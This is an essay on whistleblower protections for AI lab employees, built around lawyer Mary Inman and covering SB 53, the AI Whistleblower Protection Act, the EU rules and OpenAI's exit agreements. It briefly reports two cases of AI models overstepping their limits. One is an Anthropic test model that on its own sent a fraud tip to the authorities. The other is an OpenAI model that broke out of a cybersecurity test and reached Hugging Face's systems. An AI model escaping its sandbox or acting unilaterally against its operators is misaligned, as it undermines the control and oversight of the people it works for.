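# Mary Inman's case for protected channels for AI lab employees who raise safety concerns

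## Who Mary Inman is and what she argues

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. Mary Inman, an American lawyer, has represented whistleblowers for three decades, mostly people who exposed fraud against the US government. Since 2025 she has also commented occasionally on a newer group, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Some of them think their employers' products could do grave harm. But causing the harm they fear often breaks no clear law, and their contracts limit what they may tell outsiders. The case for protected channels is that these employees need a way to report their concerns inside the company, to a regulator or through a lawyer without being punished for it.

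Parts of the case for protected channels come from Inman, parts from her law firm and Psst, a nonprofit whose board she chairs, and a good deal from AI employees. No single essay by Inman makes the whole case.

### Three decades of fraud cases

According to her profile on the website of her firm, Whistleblower Partners, Mary Inman has spent 30 years on cases under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, and under the whistleblower programmes of agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets. Much of this work involves health insurance. One client, a doctor named James Taylor, alleged that the insurer Kaiser Permanente had made its Medicare patients look sicker than they were to collect higher payments. The case settled in 2026 for $581 million.

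Inman became known outside that field for representing Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos. She also worked with Ifeoma Ozoma, a whistleblower at Pinterest, and The Signals Network, a support organisation, on The Tech Worker Handbook, a guide to lowering the risks of speaking up in the technology industry. Her tip in the handbook's *Fifteen Lessons Learned* is to use secure apps such as Signal and ProtonMail to talk to lawyers and other helpers.

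Inman spent ten years at Constantine Cannon, including three in London from 2017, then left with about a dozen colleagues to found a smaller firm, Whistleblower Partners. On the podcast Conversations with Stephen Kamugasa (2025), she said that the old firm's corporate clients kept creating conflicts of interest, and that whistleblowers have more trust in lawyers who never defend companies. The new firm specialises in cases that can earn its clients a government reward, so it has a commercial interest in the spread of the reward programmes she recommends.

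In March 2024 Inman published a *Newsweek* article, "The Death Toll of Whistleblowing Must End Now", with Amber Scorah and Jennifer Gibson. Scorah and Gibson founded Psst with Rebecca Petras. Psst stores insiders' information in encrypted form and connects people who report similar concerns. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2025) reported that it began taking submissions on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. Inman was a founding board member, and Psst (2026) named her as board chair in a February 2026 press release.

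### What whistleblower law does

American whistleblower law forbids employers from punishing people for making certain reports, and in some fields it pays people who make them.

Employees often see wrongdoing long before the public or the government does, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, but fear of punishment can stop them from coming forward. The ban on retaliation is meant to address that fear. An employee who loses a job over a report can bring a claim afterward and may receive back pay or be reinstated, but must first show that the report was a protected disclosure, meaning a kind of report the law covers.

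Inman recounted the history of whistleblower rewards on the Kamugasa podcast. Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, during the Civil War, when contractors were selling the army defective horses and gunpowder cut with sawdust. Outside inspectors could rarely catch this fraud but company insiders could, so the Act lets a private person sue in the government's name and keep part of what the government recovers. Under newer programmes at the SEC, the tax service and elsewhere, the whistleblower usually submits a tip and receives a share of any resulting penalty. Inman put the usual share at 10 to 30 per cent and the largest award she knew of at $275 million.

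She defends these sums as a safety net for people who may never work in their field again. In Britain, where she campaigned for rewards from 2017, many people told her that paying for information was not British. She thinks opinion began to turn when Baroness Kramer, a member of the House of Lords, started describing rewards as a kind of unemployment insurance. In late 2025 the UK tax authority began offering rewards of up to 30 per cent in cases that recover more than £1.5 million.

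Whistleblower rewards and bans on retaliation both usually depend on a report of illegal conduct. A reward is a share of a fine, judgment or settlement, and a company that has broken no law pays none of these. The legal test can be demanding. In Inman's description of a good False Claims Act case, the company must have submitted false claims knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and a technical violation that anyone might innocently commit is not enough. Legislators wrote many of the bans on retaliation to help enforce a particular body of law, so they cover only reports that somebody has violated that law. An engineer who believes that a legal product is dangerous may have no violation to report.

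Even where a law has clearly been broken, the reward route depends on the government's willingness to act. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials, and Inman called this a blow to the rule of law. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's briefing for companies, reports that SEC and Justice Department enforcement has since declined and whistleblower awards have shrunk, although regulators still prioritize AI-related conduct.

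### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI developers hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. That leaves employees among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself. Much of the later debate concerns the letter's claim that "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". The signatories added that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

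Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from DeepMind. Seven signed by name, but only one of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, still worked at either company. The four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The effort grew out of Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left that spring, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports AI insiders. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge.

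The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by holding back economic benefits that a person has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
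4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

With the last request, the signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first. They claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only until then. All four requests went to companies, not legislators. A company that grants them by policy can in principle reverse that policy, whereas Inman's practice depends on rights that a court can enforce.

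OpenAI answered the same day. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The hotline was about two months old and the committee about a week. They partly met the second request by giving staff a place inside the company to raise concerns, but neither offered a route to a regulator or an independent body. Daniel Ziegler, one of the signatories, told CNN that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

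Some readers found the charges thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* offered one explanation, that the signatories' agreements with the company forbade them to say more. That may well be right, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how serious the undisclosed concerns were.

### What Inman has said about AI

No comment by Inman on the June 2024 letter has turned up, and Whistleblower Partners' lists of her articles, press coverage and talks have no entry for that month. Her recorded remarks on AI start in 2025 and are mostly brief. In May and June of that year she took part in two events on corporate compliance "in the age of AI", one at a health insurance conference. On the Kamugasa podcast of 10 August, she joked that even the robots were now blowing the whistle, referring to a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a model instructed to act boldly found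 fraud at a fictional drug company and sent a tip to the authorities.

Inman's longest comment on an AI employee concerns Suchir Balaji, who resigned from OpenAI, accused it of misusing copyrighted material and died in November 2024. Police ruled his death a suicide, a finding his family rejects. On the August podcast, Inman had mentioned him among whistleblowers who took their own lives. She was more careful in an interview that her firm dates to 17 September 2025, saying that she did not know enough of the facts to make a statement (Frost, *Exclusive Interview on the OpenAI Whistleblower*, RocaNews). She also said that his case did not follow the usual "playbook", in which a company turns on an employee who has raised a problem, because he seemed to have resigned. The case is therefore poor evidence that AI companies retaliate. It also does not illustrate the gap that the letter described,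 because Balaji alleged a breach of copyright law.

Later that month she reposted another user's praise for the whistleblower protections in SB 53, California's new law on advanced AI. She stated her position most clearly on 3 December, when Inman (2025) posted on Bluesky that transparency must come before trust in AI. She reported that her firm had signed a letter with the AI Whistleblower Initiative urging Congress not to override state AI laws, because doing so would erase key protections for AI whistleblowers. On 26 February 2026 the news site Rest of World included her in Rina Chandran's article "The next AI whistleblower could come from anywhere in the world". The headline fits her long-standing advice to foreign whistleblowers, given since before her work on AI, that they need not be American to use American programmes.

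### The argument in four premises

Put together, the statements of Inman, her organisations and the AI employees make an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

1. *Insiders know what outsiders cannot.* Inman makes the general claim. A well-placed employee, she said on the podcast, can give investigators a roadmap to a fraud. The letter's signatories applied the idea to AI, and Gibson did the same for Psst in February 2026.
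2. *The law mainly protects reports of illegality.* The signatories said this outright. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, a paper with two co-authors from Psst, added that AI employees had no dedicated protections and relied on patchy state laws. Inman's account of the False Claims Act fits the premise, though she does not present it as a complaint.
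3. *Many AI risks break no clear law.* This is again the signatories' claim. One of them, William Saunders, raised it at a Senate hearing in September 2024, where Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that vague laws discourage people from coming forward, as UntoldMag recounts. Inman's recorded remarks do not contain it. Psst's founders come close in Psst's *About US*, where they invite people to deposit as little as one worrying line of code.
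4. *Contracts and fear of retaliation keep people silent.* On fear, Inman is the main witness. The point about contracts comes from the signatories, and Psst's founders likewise write that legal threats keep important information from coming out.
5. *Therefore these people need protected channels.* Psst's founders say so in nearly those words. The signatories asked companies to provide such channels, and Inman's December post defends the state laws that protect people who use them.

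Inman illustrates the fear of retaliation with her clients' experiences. One client did well in job interviews for years until prospective employers asked for references, and others with doctorates or senior careers in finance ended up walking dogs. She also cites research on people who exposed fraud in the drug industry, which found high rates of divorce, alcohol abuse and depression. But people tend to hire a whistleblower lawyer once things have gone wrong or look likely to, so her cases show how bad retaliation can get but are weak evidence of how common it is. None of the clients she describes worked at an AI company.

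Inman also argues that listening to employees makes companies more profitable. As proof, she cites business school researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who studied records from a large provider of internal hotlines and found that companies with more reports were more profitable. Another possible explanation is that well-managed companies both earn more and hear more from their staff.

Her experience applies least well to the premise that many AI risks involve no illegal conduct. In the cases she describes, the insider reports something that has already happened, and invoices, medical records or other witnesses can usually confirm it. In 99 per cent of her cases, she said, others can corroborate the story, so her client never has to testify. An AI researcher who thinks a model is unsafe is often making a forecast, and colleagues with the same data may disagree. If the conduct is also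 lawful, the government has no money to recover and therefore no reward to pay. The legal tools Inman uses would then help that researcher only if the same facts also revealed a violation of an existing law, such as a false statement to investors about safety.

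## When a danger breaks no law

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected people one industry or one kind of wrongdoing at a time. Federal law protects railway workers, for example, when they report hazardous conditions. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI workers, so an AI employee who wants to report a danger has to find an existing law that covers the report.

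### What four existing laws cover

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron. It protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud, certain other frauds or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under the law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later extended it to employees of a publicly traded company's contractors. An engineer at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded, therefore has a better claim than one at a lab without public shareholders.

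The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 has a separate ban on retaliation that also covers private companies, because they too can defraud investors. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who is fired after telling only a manager cannot use it.

The False Claims Act protects employees, contractors and agents who try to stop fraud against the government. It matters to AI workers only if their company sells to the government or receives federal money.

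California Labor Code section 1102.5 is the broadest of the four. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for employees of the leading AI companies, most of which have their headquarters in the state. It protects employees who tell a government agency or a manager that their employer has broken any federal, state or local law or regulation. Employees who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they had reasonable cause to believe the law was broken. The section also applies to people whose job is to report problems, which matters for safety researchers. Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that in some other states an employer can argue that a researcher who raised a risk was merely doing their job.

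### One report, three sets of facts

Suppose a safety researcher in California believes her company released a model without adequately testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. She tells her manager and then a federal agency. In one version, the company has said nothing false and broken no commitment. In a second, it had assured investors that its testing was thorough. In a third, it skipped a test required by its own safety framework, the document an AI company publishes to explain how it will assess and limit severe risks.

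| Does the law protect her report? | Poor testing only | Company misled investors | Company broke its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Yes, if the company is listed or closely tied to one that is | Only if it also misled investors |
| Dodd-Frank | No | Yes, once she reports to the SEC | Only if it also misled investors and she reports to the SEC |
| False Claims Act | No | Only if it also defrauded the government | Only if it also defrauded the government |
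| California section 1102.5 | No | Yes | Yes, since January 2026, if SB 53 required the framework |

In the first version, none of the four laws helps her. LawAI uses almost the same example and reaches the same answer for California. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company that behaves worse. It learns that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold still think it highly uncertain that the company has broken the law, although a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster.

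That was in mid-2025. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited materially false statements about catastrophic risk and required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. If one of those companies breaks its framework, it now violates state law, so section 1102.5 also covers employees who report it. New safety rules extend whistleblower protection even when they don't mention whistleblowers, because they create new violations to report. This practical effect supports Inman's opposition to a federal override of state AI laws. If Congress cancelled the duty to follow a framework, the researcher in the third version would probably lose her protection under section 1102.5.

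### Reporting a different offence

When the law doesn't protect a warning about danger, a lawyer can look for an offence in the same facts. Federal law already offers protection, a possible reward or both to AI workers who report deception of investors, exaggerated claims about what an AI product does, money laundering, antitrust crimes or breaches of sanctions. Lawyers who bring cases under reward programmes, as Inman does, are familiar with these subjects.

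Reporting a false statement to investors will be enough for some AI employees, but it changes the question that the authorities investigate. The SEC will examine what the company told investors and whether it mattered to the value of their shares. It has no particular expertise in biological weapons, and a successful case may end in a fine while the model stays in use. The researcher may also know a lot about the tests and nothing about what executives told investors.

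The approach also works worst against a company that makes few promises. Employees can report a company that breaks its detailed, published safety commitments, but they may have nothing to report if it tests just as badly and never claimed to test well.

### The public policy exception

Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, thinks the gap in protection is smaller than the signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter supposed. Courts in about 45 states, including California, recognise public-policy exceptions to an employer's usual freedom to fire people. Kohn argued that these exceptions should protect an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact even if nobody has broken a law, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024).

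He has a point. LawAI explains that judges have developed these exceptions case by case, and that whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety. A court might well be reluctant to side with a company that fired someone for a well-founded warning about a biological weapon.

An employee has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled. The exceptions vary widely between states, and LawAI notes that even a lawyer often cannot predict whether they will apply. They also typically deal with dismissal, so it is unclear whether they cover demotion and other pressure. California's version is narrower than Kohn's description suggests, because its courts require the policy to rest on a constitutional provision, a statute or a regulation. A general public interest in avoiding catastrophe would not be enough, so the employee's lawyer would still have to find a specific law, though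 only one that supports the policy, not one the company has broken. Kohn has shown that an employee without a violation to report may still win, but for someone weighing a career and a large holding of company shares, that is much less useful than knowing in advance whether they are protected.

### Kim's suit against xAI

A case now before a California court raises several of these questions. Devin Kim, an engineer, joined Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2024 and worked on its chatbot, Grok. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, alleging that co-founder Jimmy Ba had fired him on 15 September 2025 for raising safety concerns. His lawyers' filing, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), gives only his side, and no ruling has been found.

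Kim says he warned colleagues in January and July 2025 that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. He asked for stronger tests of biological risk and for training to make the model refuse dangerous questions. He and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, also studied whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and Kim sent a report on this to the legal department. He alleges that Ba called AI safety useless and fired him the week he was due to present to the company's leadership.

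The warnings about weapons closely resemble the first version of the researcher's story. To bring them under section 1102.5, Kim's lawyers had to connect them to particular laws. They cite a federal ban on distributing instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction to someone who plans violence. But that crime requires knowledge of the person's plans, and the complaint alleges only that xAI "knew or had reason to know" of them. It is hard to see how either would usually be true of a company whose chatbot answers strangers. For the racial bias, the lawyers cite language in California's Government Code that no one "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI, which reads more like a principle than a prohibition. They also argue that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased.

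Kim does not have to prove that xAI broke any of these laws, only that he had reasonable cause to think his reports disclosed a violation. Even so, the gravest danger he raised seems to fit these laws least well. Much of what he says he reported concerned what Grok might do in the future, and xAI can argue that a forecast does not disclose a violation.

His lawyers also make a version of Kohn's argument, claiming that the dismissal violated public policy. They rely partly on the same Government Code passage, which calls for "proactive guardrails" against risks including bioterrorism. A ruling on that claim would show whether such a statement can protect an employee who warned of a danger. The court may never rule on it, since the parties could settle or the outcome could depend on why Ba fired him. Kim says Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and later gave Hendrycks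 shifting explanations.

He cannot rely on SB 53, which took effect more than three months after his dismissal.

### Laws that protect warnings of danger

A few laws protect reports of danger even when the danger breaks no law. Federal employees have had such protection for decades. New York's whistleblower law covers dangers to public health and safety, and Illinois protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. The Right to Warn signatories' claim that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity is therefore true of most American whistleblower law, but not all of it.

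SB 53 brought a narrower version of this test to California's AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would create a broader version nationwide.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must reasonably believe | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or the developer has violated SB 53 | The company failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, broke federal law in its AI work, or left AI technology open to theft |
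| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Who may receive the report | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The US Attorney General, a regulator or law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct |

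SB 53 would protect the researcher in all three versions of her story if her fear of a catastrophe was reasonable, because her job is to assess such risks and the law lists help with a biological weapon as one way a catastrophe could happen. For people like her, California has closed much of the gap that the signatories described in 2024.

A colleague on the product team who saw the same test results would have no protection under SB 53. LawAI described an early draft that covered employees and contractors of the leading AI companies generally, but Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That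 risk must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or escaping its developer's control. A model that gives instructions for a conventional bomb falls outside the list, however many people the bomb might kill. Two whistleblower lawyers point out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the law also does not expressly let whistleblowers recover lost earnings or damages for distress.

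The federal bill has no casualty threshold. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) illustrate the bill's value with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who told the government about that risk beforehand. A warning of a break-in on that scale would be unlikely to meet SB 53's threshold but might well count as a substantial and specific danger under the bill.

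The bill's wording also creates a problem, however. It protects reports that a company failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, and Gitau and colleagues argue that an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In the researcher's case, the company did run some tests. She and her employer disagree about whether those tests were adequate, and she might have to win that argument just to qualify for protection. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. That seems right, since "substantial and specific" is already a demanding standard. Bullock and Arnold expect that standard to exclude fears about highly speculative future harms, which could include some of the long-range risks that worry AI researchers most.

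The bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, so a report that a company had broken its SB 53 framework would qualify only if it also revealed a danger or a federal offence. The bill also does not clearly protect employees of outside organisations that test models before release, because they do not work for the company whose conduct they may need to report.

Congress has not enacted any of this. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 15 May 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still listed it there in July 2026. In June 2026, its Republican sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A House discussion draft from the same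 month, Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes a section against retaliation. No record of a vote on any of the three had turned up by early December 2026.

### The European rules

The European Union still ties whistleblower protection to illegal conduct, but its AI Act makes more conduct illegal. The Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing such a model after inadequate tests can itself be an infringement. The Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements, and the version adopted in 2024 set that protection to begin on 2 August 2026. Some of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems begin later, so there is no breach of them to report until then.

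The Directive also requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give the whistleblower feedback within three months. Unlike SB 53 or the American bill, it can protect someone who goes public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

The Directive is of doubtful value to an employee in California, because it works through the national laws of EU member states, and an American court would not ordinarily apply them to a dismissal in Palo Alto. Kim's complaint alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a new coding model to avoid testing that EU law required, until Musk intervened. This is the allegation in the complaint that comes closest to a plain breach of an AI safety law. But Kim does not list it among the concerns he reported, and section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, not European law.

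## Agreements that keep employees silent

AI lab employees may have signed contracts that seem to forbid them from raising safety concerns, even where the law would protect them for doing so. Inman has said little on the record about these contracts. The case against the contracts comes mostly from former OpenAI employees, the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper and Stephen Kohn's law firm.

### What the contracts can and cannot forbid

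A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an employee from sharing the company's confidential information. Employees usually sign one when they join, and it still applies after they leave. Without it, a researcher could take a new training method to a competitor. But an NDA cannot lawfully stop anyone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected violation of law.

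A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are public. It often appears in an exit agreement, the contract a company asks a departing employee to sign, usually in return for severance pay. California does not let such an agreement stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. That exception does not cover criticism of a dangerous but legal product.

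A mandatory arbitration clause requires employees to take disputes with the company to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It does not stop them from reporting a danger. Congress has banned these clauses for retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, but courts enforce them in most other employment disputes. Because the proceedings are usually private, colleagues and the public may never learn what the employee alleged. Arbitrators can also enforce non-disparagement clauses. In 2025 one ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive who had signed such a clause, to stop promoting her memoir criticizing the company. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* mentions Meta's action against her alongside its dismissal of about 20 employees for sharing internal information with journalists.

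### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreement imposed duties that employees had not accepted when they joined. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed that the agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning company shares or similar rights they had already earned. Many OpenAI employees received most of their expected pay as equity, so refusing could cost them millions of dollars. A California employment lawyer told Vox that the threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

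*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, says that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements with the company. It notes that outsiders could easily take former employees' silence to mean that they had no serious criticisms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. According to AIWI, he did not yet know what he would want to say but wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He expected to lose equity that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI publicly, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from supporting that criticism with inside information.

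Documents that Vox published on 22 May show how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a release. They had 60 days to sign or lose their vested equity. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said it would bar him from future tender offers, the occasional chances for employees of a private company to sell their shares. He would have kept his shares but had no clear way to sell them.

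Chief executive Sam Altman apologised on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. But in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave the company wide powers to cancel equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier, but he had signed the letter that set out the 60-day deadline. It is hard to believe that nobody senior understood a threat that OpenAI's representatives were repeating in emails, even though executives do sign papers they have not read closely.

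OpenAI then promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses unless those clauses bound the company too, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo appears to have kept his.

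The release confused at least one former employee, who received an email lifting the ban on criticism, then realised that the secrecy clause still seemed to apply and asked for permission before telling anyone. OpenAI's promises also did not change the law, so another company could still ask for similar terms. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop companies from using contracts to waive the rights it creates.

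### Rule 21F-17 and the complaint to the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule's text, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, lists threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement as a form of impeding. The rule applies to any "person", which in law includes a private company such as OpenAI. A company can break the rule without intending to silence anyone, as Allen Matkins' *What, If Anything, Impedes The SEC's Whistleblower Rule?* notes.

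In July 2024 the Washington Post disclosed that one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's agreements. Kohn's firm represented them; Inman's had no known part in the case. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

1. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
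2. Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
3. Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained securities violations.
4. Employees had to give up the compensation that Congress intended for whistleblowers.

The last of these would have prevented employees from seeking the whistleblower rewards that Inman recommends. The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained an NDA, fine the company for the improper ones and make it tell past and current employees about their right to report.

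WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August asking for the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. AIWI reports that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint.

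The complaint looked strong. One OpenAI clause leaked in May forbade derogatory statements to "any third party", which literally includes the SEC. The agency had punished similar terms before. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, and in January 2024 J.P. Morgan's securities business paid $18 million. But companies usually settle these cases, so judges have rarely tested the SEC's broad reading of its rule. After seven more settlements, Bishop's *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* raised the possibility that the agency had gone too far. Other AI companies' contracts are mostly secret, so there is no good basis for saying that such agreements often break the rule across the industry.

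A finding against OpenAI would also have done little for an employee whose concern is purely about safety. The rule protects communication with the SEC about securities violations. It does not cover a researcher who tells a newspaper, or even a health agency, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even if the company had also misled investors, the rule would not let her repeat the warning publicly.

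Debevoise reported in March 2026 that the SEC had since given less priority to enforcing Rule 21F-17, and that it awarded whistleblowers only $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, a steep drop. The firm still advises companies to check their confidentiality and severance agreements against the rule, because a later administration could enforce it more strictly.

### Why a weak clause still deters

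OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism may never have been enforceable. A commenter in *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees* argued that contract law generally does not let one side impose new terms without promising something new in return, and OpenAI was offering people equity they already owned. The commenter had not seen the contracts or researched California law, so the argument is only a sensible first guess.

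A departing employee with seven days to decide cannot wait for a court to rule on the agreement. Even with a good chance of winning, the employee may not want to risk losing most of their savings, and one lawsuit against a former colleague could frighten everyone else.

Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a different account in a comment on the LessWrong post. She had signed OpenAI's agreement and later learned from lawyers that it was probably unenforceable. She could not recall fear of financial penalties affecting her decisions, but wrote that signing had probably had some effect because she wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. Barnes also thought that ordinary NDAs did more to suppress criticism than non-disparagement clauses, since they cover anything an employee has seen inside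 the company. If she is right, the reforms of May 2024 removed the most shocking restriction but left ordinary NDAs, which matter more, in place.

Equity can discourage employees from criticizing their company even without a contract clause that penalizes it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his first shares there would have vested, and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Nobody had threatened to take his shares. Employees who stay long enough to earn shares have a financial reason not to alarm investors, which whistleblower laws cannot remove.

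### Trade secrets

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Anthropic publicly endorsed one such bill, SB 53, in September 2025. OpenAI (2026) also cites national security as a reason to keep its confidentiality agreements, which let employees raise concerns but not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

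The worry is reasonable, because proof that a model can help with a biological weapon might include the dangerous instructions themselves, and a description of a weak safeguard could help someone get around it. Once an employee has published such material, nobody can take it back.

Protecting trade secrets is a much stronger argument against telling the public than against telling the government. Officials already receive trade secrets from drug companies and banks. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects leaks to the press. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects disclosures to the government but not to the press, though it covers only suspected violations of law and so leaves out dangers that break no law. The objection is stronger against the final request in the Right to Warn letter, which would allow publication as a last resort.

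### The campaign for published policies

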